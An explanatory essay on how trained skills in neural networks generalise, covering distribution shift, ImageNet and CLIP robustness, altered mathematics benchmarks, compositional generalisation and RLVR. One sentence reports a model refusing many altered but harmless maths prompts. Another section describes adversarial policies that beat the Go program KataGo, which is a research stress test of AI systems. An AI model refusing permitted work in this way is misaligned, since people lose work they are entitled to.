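# How narrowly trained skills generalise in neural networks

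## What would it mean for a trained skill to be narrow?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training means using examples to set those values. Generalisation is what the network can do with cases not in those examples. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 400 papers that test generalisation in language systems and found little agreement on what good generalisation looks like. Some networks do well on material like their examples and badly on everything else, while others learn something widely useful from a narrow set of exercises. The difference matters because developers can train a network on only a small part of the work that people will later give it.

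### How a network acquires a skill

During training, a network receives an input, such as "47 + 38 =", and produces an output. A formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the desired one. An algorithm then works out which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and moves them all slightly that way. Over many examples, the errors shrink. This procedure doesn't specify how the network should reach its answers, so any parameter settings that give the same low loss are equally good for the purposes of training.

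A modern language model goes through several stages of training, each with different material. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This gives it its command of language, most of its factual knowledge and a rough ability at many tasks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate given answers, which teaches it to follow instructions and can add a particular skill. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own attempts instead of imitating given answers, usually with a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning written before the answer). An automatic check passes or fails each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. RLVR therefore suits mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked automatically. To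 measure what any one stage contributes, researchers compare the result with the base model, which is the model before that stage. A base model may be only pretrained, or it may already have been fine-tuned.

### Distribution, shift and transfer

Suppose a model is trained to add numbers of at most two digits, from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. There are 10,000 such sums, counting 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 separately. The training distribution is the range of examples together with how often each one appears. A trainer could draw the sums evenly or copy them from schoolbooks. The range would be the same, but the training distributions would differ because 2 + 2 would be far more common than 87 + 69 in the schoolbook sums.

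The traditional test sets aside a random sample of examples before training and measures how well the network handles them. Hupkes and colleagues describe how this was standard practice for decades. Researchers then found that some systems with human-level scores on such tests failed when the test data differed systematically from the training data. A test with such a difference is called out-of-distribution, and the difference is called the distribution shift. Calling a test out-of-distribution tells the reader little unless one also says how its data differ from the training data.

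Probability notation helps here. Write *x* for the input and *y* for the correct output. The distribution of examples splits into two factors:

*p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)*

The factor *p(x)* is how often each input occurs, and *p(y | x)* is which output is right for a given input. Statisticians call a change in *p(x)* alone covariate shift, as when the numbers get larger but the arithmetic stays the same. Hupkes and colleagues call a change in *p(y | x)* alone label shift. For example, 27 + 15 is 42 in base 10 but 43 in base 9. Nothing in the digits shows that base 9 is meant, so experimenters state it in the question ("in base 9"), which turns the changed rule into a new kind of input.

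Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another, and it is negative when performance falls. Establishing transfer requires measuring performance on the second task both before and after training, because a model that subtracts well after training on addition may have subtracted just as well before.

### Five ways for a test to be new

| What is new | A test for the model trained on two-digit sums |
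|---|---|
| The inputs, with the task unchanged | 47 + 38 inside a story about bus tickets, full of irrelevant detail |
| The combination of parts | (47 + 38) − 21, after separate practice in addition and subtraction |
| The length | 4,738 + 2,585 |
| The subject | A question in chemistry, or a program with a fault in it |
| The form of the same knowledge | "Which number added to 47 gives 85?" |

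Changed inputs may lie within the range of the training examples but have been rare there, like 87 + 69 in the schoolbooks. Greater length is a harsher test, because a training set of two-digit sums contains no four-digit ones, however large it is. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (2024) makes the same point about new combinations: in both cases, the support of the test distribution (the set of inputs with any chance of occurring) extends beyond that of the training distribution. The two cases still differ, since a longer sum repeats a step the model was trained on, while a new combination joins steps that appeared only separately in training.

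*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tests generalisation separately on longer problems, on altered inputs for the same skill, and on complex tasks that need skills the training left out. For the altered inputs, models built binary search trees, a branching arrangement of sorted data, with varying degrees of lopsidedness. The trained model beat its base model at every degree tested, so the training helped beyond its own inputs. To tell whether the skill transferred undiminished, one has to compare the trained model's scores on these trees with its scores on the familiar ones.

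A change of form can be very slight. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, test whether models give the same answer to A + B and B + A, and whether they can still add when other symbols replace the digits. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites failures of both kinds in models that were good at ordinary sums.

### The question in psychology

Psychologists argued about transfer long before anyone trained a neural network. A popular nineteenth-century doctrine held that studying Latin and mathematics strengthens general faculties such as memory and reasoning, which then help with every other task. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. They had people practise marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s* until they were much faster, and tested their marking of words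 before and after the practice. In another experiment, people learned to estimate the areas of rectangles, and improved less on other shapes than on rectangles.

The two psychologists concluded that practising one activity probably improves another only where the two have identical elements. These elements can be quite general. Someone who discovers that she always guesses too low can correct for it with triangles as well as rectangles. The idea is weak because it can't be used to make predictions until someone identifies the elements, and two tasks that seem unrelated may share a mental step.

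Later psychologists distinguish near transfer, to tasks that resemble the practised one, from far transfer, to tasks that do not. For someone who has practised two-digit sums, applying the skill to three-digit sums would be near transfer, and applying it to contract law would be far transfer. There is no agreed way to measure the distance to tasks between these extremes.

### Compartmentalised or integrated

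Two opposed hypotheses about networks come from this dispute. One is that a skill is compartmentalised, meaning that the network can use it only in the form or context in which it learned it. The other is that the skill is integrated, meaning that it is shared across forms and contexts, so learning in one helps in the others.

A narrow skill and a general one can both fit the same training examples perfectly. *Learning to Execute* (2014), an early attempt to have a network predict the output of computer programs, warns that a network could memorise every two-digit sum and handle longer sums by splitting them into two-digit pieces. If it ignored any carry between the pieces, it would still score 100% on two-digit sums. On four-digit sums it would score 50.5%, because it would be right only when the numbers formed by the last two digits add up to 99 or less. On six-digit sums it would be right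 about a quarter of the time. A network that had learned to carry would stay near 100% on all three. *Learning to Execute* could not determine how far its network relied on memory, because it tested the network on the same distribution it used for training.

The two hypotheses predict different results outside the training distribution. If the skill is compartmentalised, scores should fall when the form changes, and fall most where training examples were scarcest. Further training on one form should not change scores on the others. If the skill is integrated, scores should be similar across forms, and improving one should improve the rest.

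Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested the first of these contrasts in *Reasoning or Reciting?* They took 11 tasks that language models did well, including two-digit addition, and changed a background condition in each while keeping the reasoning procedure the same. For addition, they changed the number base from 10 to 8, 9, 11 or 16. The four models they tested, of which GPT-4 was the strongest, mostly did better than chance under the changed conditions but consistently worse than under the usual ones. In arithmetic, some fell from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy. All four added better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are much more common in computing, so the pattern looks like an effect of how often the training text used each base. The models date from early 2023, so the study is now more useful for its design than as a description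 of what current systems can do.

Wu and colleagues also found that a model's scores under usual and altered conditions tended to rise and fall together across harder and easier versions of a task, which pure recitation would not produce. They concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. Evidence from inside networks also supports a middle position. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) traces arithmetic in language models to a "bag of heuristics": many neurons, each responding to a specific pattern of inputs, which yield the right answer only in combination. This is neither a table of sums nor the method taught in school. It seems best to treat the two hypotheses as the ends of a scale and ask where a given skill falls on it.

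### What a low score leaves open

It is tempting to read every drop in a new setting as proof that the skill is compartmentalised. Often the drop has another cause.

A model may fail a new test because it lacks the skill being tested or because it lacks another skill the test requires. Lewis and Mitchell gave language models letter-string analogies in a shuffled alphabet, saw scores fall, and took this as a sign that the models' analogical ability depended on similarity to training data. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) replies that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions in a list, that language models are notoriously bad at counting, and that the results suggest a specific difficulty with counting rather than a general inability to solve analogies. The same worry applies, less strongly, to the number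 bases. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 has one more digit to reason about, and that sums in base 9 have more digits on average.

A model may also have a skill that the question fails to elicit. For example, a model asked to add in base 9 may add in base 10 instead. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by giving the same instruction with a much easier task, naming the next number. In base 9, 30 follows 28, so a model that gives this answer has at least taken the base into account. They also put up to 16 worked examples before the addition question. This narrowed the gap, but it stayed substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16. If a few examples in the prompt had closed it with no change to the parameters, it would have been wrong to call the skill compartmentalised, because the model could use it in the new setting.

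Scores also depend on the grader. A program that looks for "85" will mark "eighty-five" wrong, even though the addition is correct. This answer-format effect can be large when training has changed the way a model writes.

High scores can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure how rare their altered conditions are in pretraining text, so the true gap on unseen conditions could be wider than the one they measured.

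### Why "out-of-distribution" is hard to define

The adding machine has a clear boundary: anything beyond 99 + 99 lies outside it. The boundary is harder to identify for a model pretrained on much of the web, partly because of secrecy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the training mixture is usually opaque, so it is hard to state exactly which target distributions it covers. Hupkes and colleagues found so many studies that assumed a shift without checking for one that they named the practice "assumed shift". Linguists test people's grasp of word endings with made-up words, but the review by Hupkes and colleagues notes that this test is much less informative for a large language model, because without its training data no one can tell whether the words were new to it.

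Publishing the data would solve only part of the problem. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, argues that the usual method of testing on categories absent from training doesn't work when the training material is open-ended and has no fixed list of categories. A model also has several training distributions, one for each stage of training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, propose to define the term separately for each stage: an input is out-of-distribution for a stage if its probability under that stage's data is below some chosen threshold. A coding request in an odd format may be ordinary for pretraining but out-of-distribution for SFT, and a model that fails on it is then failing to follow instructions rather than lacking knowledge. This definition is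 an improvement, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and almost any long sentence is improbable in the sense that no one has written it before.

Researchers can avoid this difficulty in controlled experiments by generating every example themselves. They pick a property, such as the number of digits, then train on one side of a cutoff and test on the other. Hupkes and colleagues judge that this is often the most precise way to measure a specific aspect of generalisation. If the model has already been trained on web text, researchers can instead invent facts, such as a birthplace for a fictional person, so they know that the model has met those facts only in the form they chose. Controlled experiments are less realistic, however. A small network trained only on generated sums has none of the loosely related material that might help a web-trained model connect one skill with another,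 so its failures may exaggerate how separate skills are in larger models.

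## Does a skill survive when the inputs change but the task does not?

The first large body of evidence on this question came from image classifiers, because their task is easy to hold fixed while the images change. A banana is still a banana in a sketch or from an odd angle. The classifiers were usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2015 researchers announced a network that beat human accuracy on ImageNet's test images, and much of the work that followed examined whether such accuracy held on other kinds of images.

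### A second test made to the same recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the steps that had produced the original. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and about the same years, and paid workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Every model did worse on the 10,000 new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

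Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to the new images, not to a decade of researchers tuning their models to the old ones. If tuning were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, since they followed the longest run of it. Instead, the better models tended to lose slightly less, and the ranking barely changed. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the models scored almost exactly what they had on the old set. A small difference in how workers filtered photographs was enough to lower a good classifier's score by ten points. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which humans did about equally well on both sets.

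This orderly ranking is common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models on pairs of datasets, such as satellite images from earlier and later years. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, stretching both axes near 0% and 100%. For many pairs, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. On the satellite images, the line accounted for 98% of the variation between models. Using a bigger network or training for longer moved a model along the line but not above it, and much older methods fell on the same line. So a skill that improves on familiar inputs tends to improve on shifted ones too, with a fairly regular drop in accuracy between the two.

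But the correlation between accuracy on familiar and new inputs can break down badly. In one of the datasets, the task is to tell whether a slide of tissue contains a tumour, and the new inputs come from a hospital that stains and scans its slides differently. Models that were right 95% of the time at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can even reverse the correlation, so that the models with the best scores on familiar inputs do worst elsewhere. Where the correlation does hold, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extends it to estimating accuracy without labelled answers.

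### Effective robustness

The line creates a problem for anyone who claims to have made a model more robust. Its accuracy on shifted data may have gone up only because the model got better at everything. Taori and colleagues therefore subtract what the line predicts:

*ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))*

Here *acc₁* is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test and *acc₂* is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function *β* is a line fitted to ordinary models, and it gives the shifted accuracy expected from a model's standard accuracy. The model's effective robustness, *ρ*, is *acc₂* minus this expected accuracy.

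Taori and colleagues motivate the idea with two invented models, and we can suppose the shifted test is the rebuilt ImageNet. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on this test is roughly 1.11 times accuracy on the original, minus 20.2 points.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Shifted accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Shifted accuracy expected from the line | 68.6% | 79.7% |
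| Effective robustness | +6.4 points | −3.7 points |

Model B gets more of the shifted images right, but it has the lower effective robustness of the two, because a typical model with B's standard accuracy would have done even better. Someone who only needs the most correct answers should still choose B, so effective robustness can't replace accuracy.

Taori and colleagues applied the measure to 204 models in 213 test conditions and found that most techniques meant to make classifiers robust gave no benefit on natural shifts. Many of these techniques had worked on artificial shifts, such as added noise or blur, so the resistance they produced was itself narrow. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even that helped only a little, by about two points at best among the most accurate models on the rebuilt ImageNet and similar sets. One model trained on 300 million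 images gained nothing.

### Shortcuts

A network may handle familiar inputs using a rule that has little to do with the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Its example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images with the same arrangement very well, but did no better than guessing when the shapes were put in other places, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

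At least three rules could classify the training images: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. As with the network that adds without carrying, only a test outside the training distribution can show which rule the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which treats all parts of an image alike, could not have relied on position, so what a network learns depends on its architecture as well as its data.

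In medicine, too, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and could then make a reasonable guess from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia. Its original test score gave no sign of this.

### Did CLIP learn better, or see more?

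CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) by Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, seemed for a while to avoid these problems. It learned from 400 million images with accompanying text to match each image to its own text. To classify a picture, a user writes a short description of each class and takes the one that CLIP matches best, so no ImageNet training is needed. Across seven natural shifts, CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy.

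Radford and colleagues then specialised CLIP by fitting a new final classifier to its features using the ImageNet training set, which raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%. The gain from this narrow training was almost entirely confined to ImageNet. Average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, with a loss of 4.7 points on artistic renderings.

CLIP may have been better at handling unfamiliar images, or sketches and paintings may already have been familiar to it. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested several possible causes of its robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. To test language supervision, they recovered the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained models on the same images with and without them. The captions added no robustness. The other factors they tested added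 little, and they concluded that the training distribution was almost entirely responsible. This could be because varied images teach better features, or simply because the web collection contains the test conditions.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second reading by removing images similar to the test set from CLIP's training data. For each sketch in a test set, they measured how similar the closest ImageNet training image was. They then removed every image that was more similar to the sketch than that, about 8.3 million in total, from a web collection of about 200 million and trained CLIP again from scratch. Its accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would have scored about 14%, so effective robustness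 was still around 30 points, and near-copies of the test images clearly weren't the explanation.

A year later, several of the same researchers challenged that result in the paper *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). The deletion had removed sketches resembling the test sketches but left many others. The researchers labelled thousands of images by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings. The supposedly cleaned collection still held around 11 million renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that were, as far as they could tell, all photographs. It scored 17.8% on cleaned rendition tests, against 39.6% for CLIP trained on a random web sample of the same size. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised the score to 40.8% and barely affected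 its recognition of photographs.

The second experiment is the better test of whether CLIP can handle a new style, because only that experiment used a style that was nearly new to the model. It suggests that most of CLIP's advantage on renditions came from having trained on renditions. Some skill still transferred, since 17.8% is far above chance among hundreds of classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score. The 2023 result still shows that CLIP can recognise a sketched dog without having seen a close match, perhaps by combining what it learned from photographs of dogs and from sketches of other things. Variety in training also seems to help, as *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports from controlled mixtures of styles.

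CLIP read digitally rendered text well but scored only 88% on handwritten digits, worse than a very simple classifier working on raw pixels. Its developers searched the training data and found almost nothing that looked like those digits. They wrote that CLIP did little about brittle generalisation and instead relied on a training set so large that everything would be in-distribution. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally failed to improve on standard models outside natural shifts, which fits that account.

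### What theory allows

Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new domain. Write *e(h)* for the error rate of classifier *h* in the old domain and *e′(h)* for its error rate in the new one. Then:

*e′(h) ≤ e(h) + ½d + λ*

The first term is the error in the old domain, which an ordinary test measures. The second depends on the divergence *d* between the domains. Two classifiers that the learning method could produce may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and *½d* is the largest such difference over all pairs. The third term, *λ*, is the best joint error, meaning the lowest total error over both domains that any single available classifier could reach. If *λ* is large, no available classifier does well in both domains, so good performance in the old one is little evidence of good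 performance in the new one.

To prove the bound, let *g* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. In the new domain, *h* can be wrong only where *g* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most *½d* more often than in the old domain. In the old domain, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which happens at most *e(h) + e(g)* of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

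The stars and moons show why the bound permits failure without predicting it. Suppose the network makes no errors on its training distribution and could also have learned to go by shape. Then *e(h)* is zero, and so is *λ*, because the shape rule works everywhere. The shape rule and the position rule always agree in the old domain but disagree about half the time once the shapes can appear anywhere, so *½d* is at least 50%. The bound therefore allows an error of 50% or more for both the position rule, which fails half the time, and the shape rule, which never fails. It can't be used to predict which of the two the network will learn.

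The bound is even looser for large networks, because they can represent so many rules that some pair will usually agree in one domain and disagree in the other. *½d* then approaches 100% and the bound becomes uninformative. Miller and colleagues make the related criticism that bounds of this kind limit how much the two accuracies can differ but predict no trend within those limits, whereas real models often follow one closely.

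### Mathematics problems with new wording

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) rebuilt part of GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems used to test language models. It turned 100 of the problems into templates, so that the names and numbers could change while the reasoning stayed the same. Scores dropped when only the numbers changed, and dropped by up to 65% when a problem gained a single clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. Suppose Ana buys 12 bus tickets on Monday and 9 on Tuesday, four of Tuesday's tickets are creased, and the problem asks how many she bought. A model that subtracts the four has perhaps learned to use every number in a school problem, which fails when one of them is irrelevant.

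Other early tests found similar weaknesses. Changing the order of the premises alone could lower performance by more than 30%, according to the summary of earlier work in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). That study applied seven kinds of change, each at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems to find where a model began to fail. Only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when given distracting context. Most changes of format and wording had little effect on the stronger models.

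School problems are now easy for the best models, so harder problems are more informative. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 fixed alterations to the text of problems from AIME, a competition for strong American school students, and tested eight models. The frontier models were largely resilient, except Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Refusals lower a score but don't show a lack of mathematical ability. Open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) did much worse, with average drops of up to 54% and complete failure on some alterations. Part of the problem was reading the altered text, which can break into fragments that were rare in a model's training data. Open-weight models also became less accurate on later problems when they had to solve several unrelated, unaltered problems in a row.

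*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that even frontier models do worse on olympiad-style problems after alterations such as new variable names, typing errors, irrelevant facts and a different setting. The paper presents these as examples, so they show that such failures occur but not how often. It also lists removing a premise so that the problem has no solution, but this changes the task itself.

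The collapse that *GSM-Symbolic* reported no longer fairly describes the strongest models. It is less clear why they improved. They may reason more generally, or their training may now include many problems with irrelevant clauses and reordered premises. The same dispute arose over CLIP, but outsiders can't settle it here because they can't remove the relevant examples from a frontier model's training data and retrain it.

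### Superhuman Go players with a blind spot

A Go program can be highly skilled without being broadly skilled. KataGo, which learned mostly by playing against itself, is stronger than any human. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although the adversary plays so poorly in general that human amateurs beat it. Its most effective method was to let KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group and then surround the ring. KataGo seemed not to detect the danger until it was too late to escape. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat KataGo without help from a computer.

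The rules of Go stayed the same, but the positions on the board changed, since two copies of KataGo playing each other would seldom form such rings. A connected group of stones is captured when it has no empty point next to it, whatever its shape, so a player who applied that rule consistently would check a ring as carefully as a line.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tried to repair the weakness. They trained the program on hand-built ring positions, then on repeated rounds of play against new adversaries, and also tried a different network architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained to beat it, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The retrained programs had apparently learned more about the specific rings they were shown than about rings in general.

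The 97% comes from an adversary that searched for failures, so it is almost no guide to how often KataGo would go wrong against an ordinary opponent. Selection has the same effect in image tests. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular network had misclassified, and Taori and colleagues found that weaker networks scored near chance on it while stronger ones improved steeply. Human champions might have blind spots too, if someone could play millions of games against a copy of them that never learned from a defeat. The search explains how KataGo's weakness was found, but not why a superhuman player had it or why it remained after training aimed directly at it. KataGo is better than any human in the positions that good play produces, but it loses to an amateur in some other legal positions.

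## Can networks combine skills they learned separately?

Recognising an unusual sketch of a dog takes only one skill, but working out (47 + 38) − 21 takes two, and the network must also use the result of the addition in the subtraction. A network that learned both operations perfectly could still fail here, because nothing in its training required it to use the result of one in the other.

### The systematicity argument

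Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks have this weakness by nature. Anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog", a property they called systematicity. They explained it by proposing that thoughts have parts, such as the idea of a dog, and that the mind applies the same rules to those parts wherever they occur. Neural networks, they argued, have no such parts or rules. Training could teach a network both sentences, but could just as easily teach it one without the other, so a network would be systematic only by chance. An engineer could build a network that imitates symbols and rules, but then the symbols and rules would explain the systematicity, and the network would only be the hardware that runs them.

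In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the argument into a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands into actions. For example, "walk left and jump twice" becomes LTURN WALK JUMP JUMP. In one version, the training commands included "walk twice", "run twice" and many other combinations, but "jump" appeared only on its own. Anyone who can follow "walk twice" and knows what "jump" means can follow "jump twice". The recurrent networks of the time got almost all the new combinations with "jump" wrong, although they did very well when the test commands were chosen at random from the whole set.

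In 2023, Lake and Baroni responded to their own challenge by training a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on a long series of small invented languages. Each language came with a few worked examples, and the network had to interpret new combinations of the same words. Because the grammar and meanings kept changing, the network couldn't rely on memorising them and had to work out what each word did from the examples. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. The trained network combined new words about as well as people did, and it made similar mistakes.

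This result refutes the claim that an ordinary network can't behave systematically unless someone builds symbols into it. It doesn't fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who asked why systematicity is the rule in human minds and not an accident of education. Lake and Baroni trained their network to combine what it had learned in every exercise, and a network trained differently might never have acquired the ability. But children also practise combining words all day, so human systematicity may owe more to training than Fodor and Pylyshyn thought.

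Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) raise a different objection in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*. A single program generated all the invented languages, so the network may have learned only what that program tends to produce. To show how a good score can mislead, they trained networks to move coloured shapes around a grid, using four of the eight possible combinations of shape, colour and direction. Three standard networks never produced a correct image for the combination least like the training ones. A network they designed got it right every time, but they had given it a tendency to copy whole rows and columns of pixels, which suits moving a shape. When the task was to rotate the shape instead, that network also failed to generalise.

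### Three kinds of new mathematics problem

It is hard to run such a test on a language model, because its pretraining text may already contain the combination in question. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, reduced this problem by generating mathematics questions from 40 templates, each of which calls for one particular method. They then chose which templates to use in further training. Following Margaret Boden's classification of creativity, they distinguish three kinds of generalisation:

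| Kind | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: a known method on a harder case | Count the rectangles whose sides lie along sides or diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional: two known methods together | Find the highest common factor of 21,385 and 2,961; separately, find the roots of a cubic polynomial | Find the highest common factor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4 |
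| Transformative: a new method | Count the different five-letter words one can make from three *c*'s, two *a*'s and two *t*'s | Count the different *n*-letter words one can make from *n* − 1 copies each of *a*, *b* and *c* |

The polynomials factorise as (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so their highest common factor is *x*² + 1. In the word problem, the familiar method is to go through the cases, which is impractical when *n* can be any number. Counting all 3ⁿ strings of *n* letters and subtracting the three that use only one letter is much easier, and gives 3ⁿ − 3.

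For the compositional test, Sun and colleagues used RLVR to train a 7-billion-parameter model on two skills separately, leaving out every problem that needed both. The model improved a great deal on the separate skills. For example, its accuracy on one type of geometry problem rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. On problems that combined two skills, it typically gained about six points or less, and on the polynomial problems described above, it did not improve.

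Scores should be lower on the combinations than on the parts, since a model that solves each part 70% of the time will solve both only 49% of the time if the two chances are independent. But by the same reasoning, large gains on the parts should have clearly raised the combined score, and they mostly didn't. The two most successful pairings were exceptions, with combined scores rising by 7.5 and 15 points. When the researchers replaced one of the practised skills with a neighbouring one, the gain shrank substantially, and when they replaced both, it often vanished or turned into a loss. So in these pairings the model seems to have used the particular skills it had practised.

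Exploratory generalisation was much better. Training on easy cases of one type of logic puzzle raised scores by 61 points on cases of the same difficulty and 53 points on harder ones, although the gains in geometry were 31 and 8 points. Transformative generalisation was mostly close to zero. In one task, practising the conventional method reduced the share of unconventional problems the model solved from 70% to 40%.

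### Programs that did combine

Several of the same researchers soon found a case where skills combined well. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. A program passed only if it gave the correct position of an object at a specified time in every test. The six types of training problem each added one complication, such as gravity or a moving or rotating container. The model made almost no progress for about 200 training steps, and then its success rate jumped to about 70%.

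The model could then write programs for pairs of complications that it had practised only separately, such as a moving container with gravity. It solved 60–70% of these problems, compared with almost none before training. It scored 70–85% on the single complications, so combining them lowered its score only a little. But its score stayed near zero on new kinds of dynamics, such as special starting conditions that make an object repeat the same path forever.

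In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also found that a model which already knew separate functions could learn through RLVR to apply one to the output of another. The functions transformed strings of letters. For example, if *g* writes a string twice and *f* reverses it, then *f*(*g*("ab")) is "baba".

Sun and colleagues propose that the skills in the simulations combine structurally, while those in the mathematics problems of *OMEGA* combine strategically. A program can handle gravity with a few lines that change an object's speed, and a moving container with a few lines that change the position of the walls. Both pieces can go in the same loop with little change. For the polynomials, knowing how to find common factors of integers helps only once the solver recognises that factors such as *x*² + 1 play the same role as prime numbers. Neither set of training problems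 contains that step, so the model has to produce it without having seen an example.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and the two experiments also used different models. It shares a weakness with Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements, because no one can use it to predict results until they can say in advance which combinations are structural.

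The experiments also differed in how much practice the models had at combining skills. Yuan and colleagues included combinations in RLVR, while *OMEGA* and the simulation study did not. However, the simulation study's model had presumably seen a lot of code in pretraining, and most programs join modules. Perhaps a model has to train on some combinations before it can produce others.

### Must the training include combinations?

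Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* They used small transformers that they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the pretraining data. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a common RLVR algorithm that compares several of the model's attempts at the same question. If all the attempts fail, the model learns nothing from that question.

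The networks learned two operations on strings. One replaced each symbol according to a fixed table, turning TSKE3 into 4EUOT. The other moved the first symbol to the end, turning 4EUOT into EUOT4. When pretraining combined each operation only with itself, the networks scored 0% on problems that mixed the two. GRPO left the score at 0%, even when the researchers applied it to mixed problems. When mixed problems made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, accuracy on them was 75% before GRPO, which added at most 10 points.

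That 75% is weaker evidence of combination than it looks. Pretraining used 67 million examples, so 2.5% is about 1.7 million examples of the tested combination, which the network had therefore practised as a third task. The failure at 0% is more informative, although a network with 45 million parameters and no other training may be worse at combining skills than a language model.

Ni and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Let *Q* be the probability that the base model answers a question correctly. Their version of RLVR rewards correct answers and penalises the model for departing from the base model, with *β* setting the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy then answers correctly with probability

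*P* = *aQ* / (1 − *Q* + *aQ*), where *a* = e^(1/*β*).

If *a* is 100, a base model's accuracy of 1% on a question rises to about 50%. An accuracy of 0.01% rises only to about 1%, and an accuracy of zero stays at zero. This explains why the model fails to learn from combinations it never solves. But the formula treats each question separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Practice on one question can therefore change *Q* for another, so the formula doesn't rule out skills combining.

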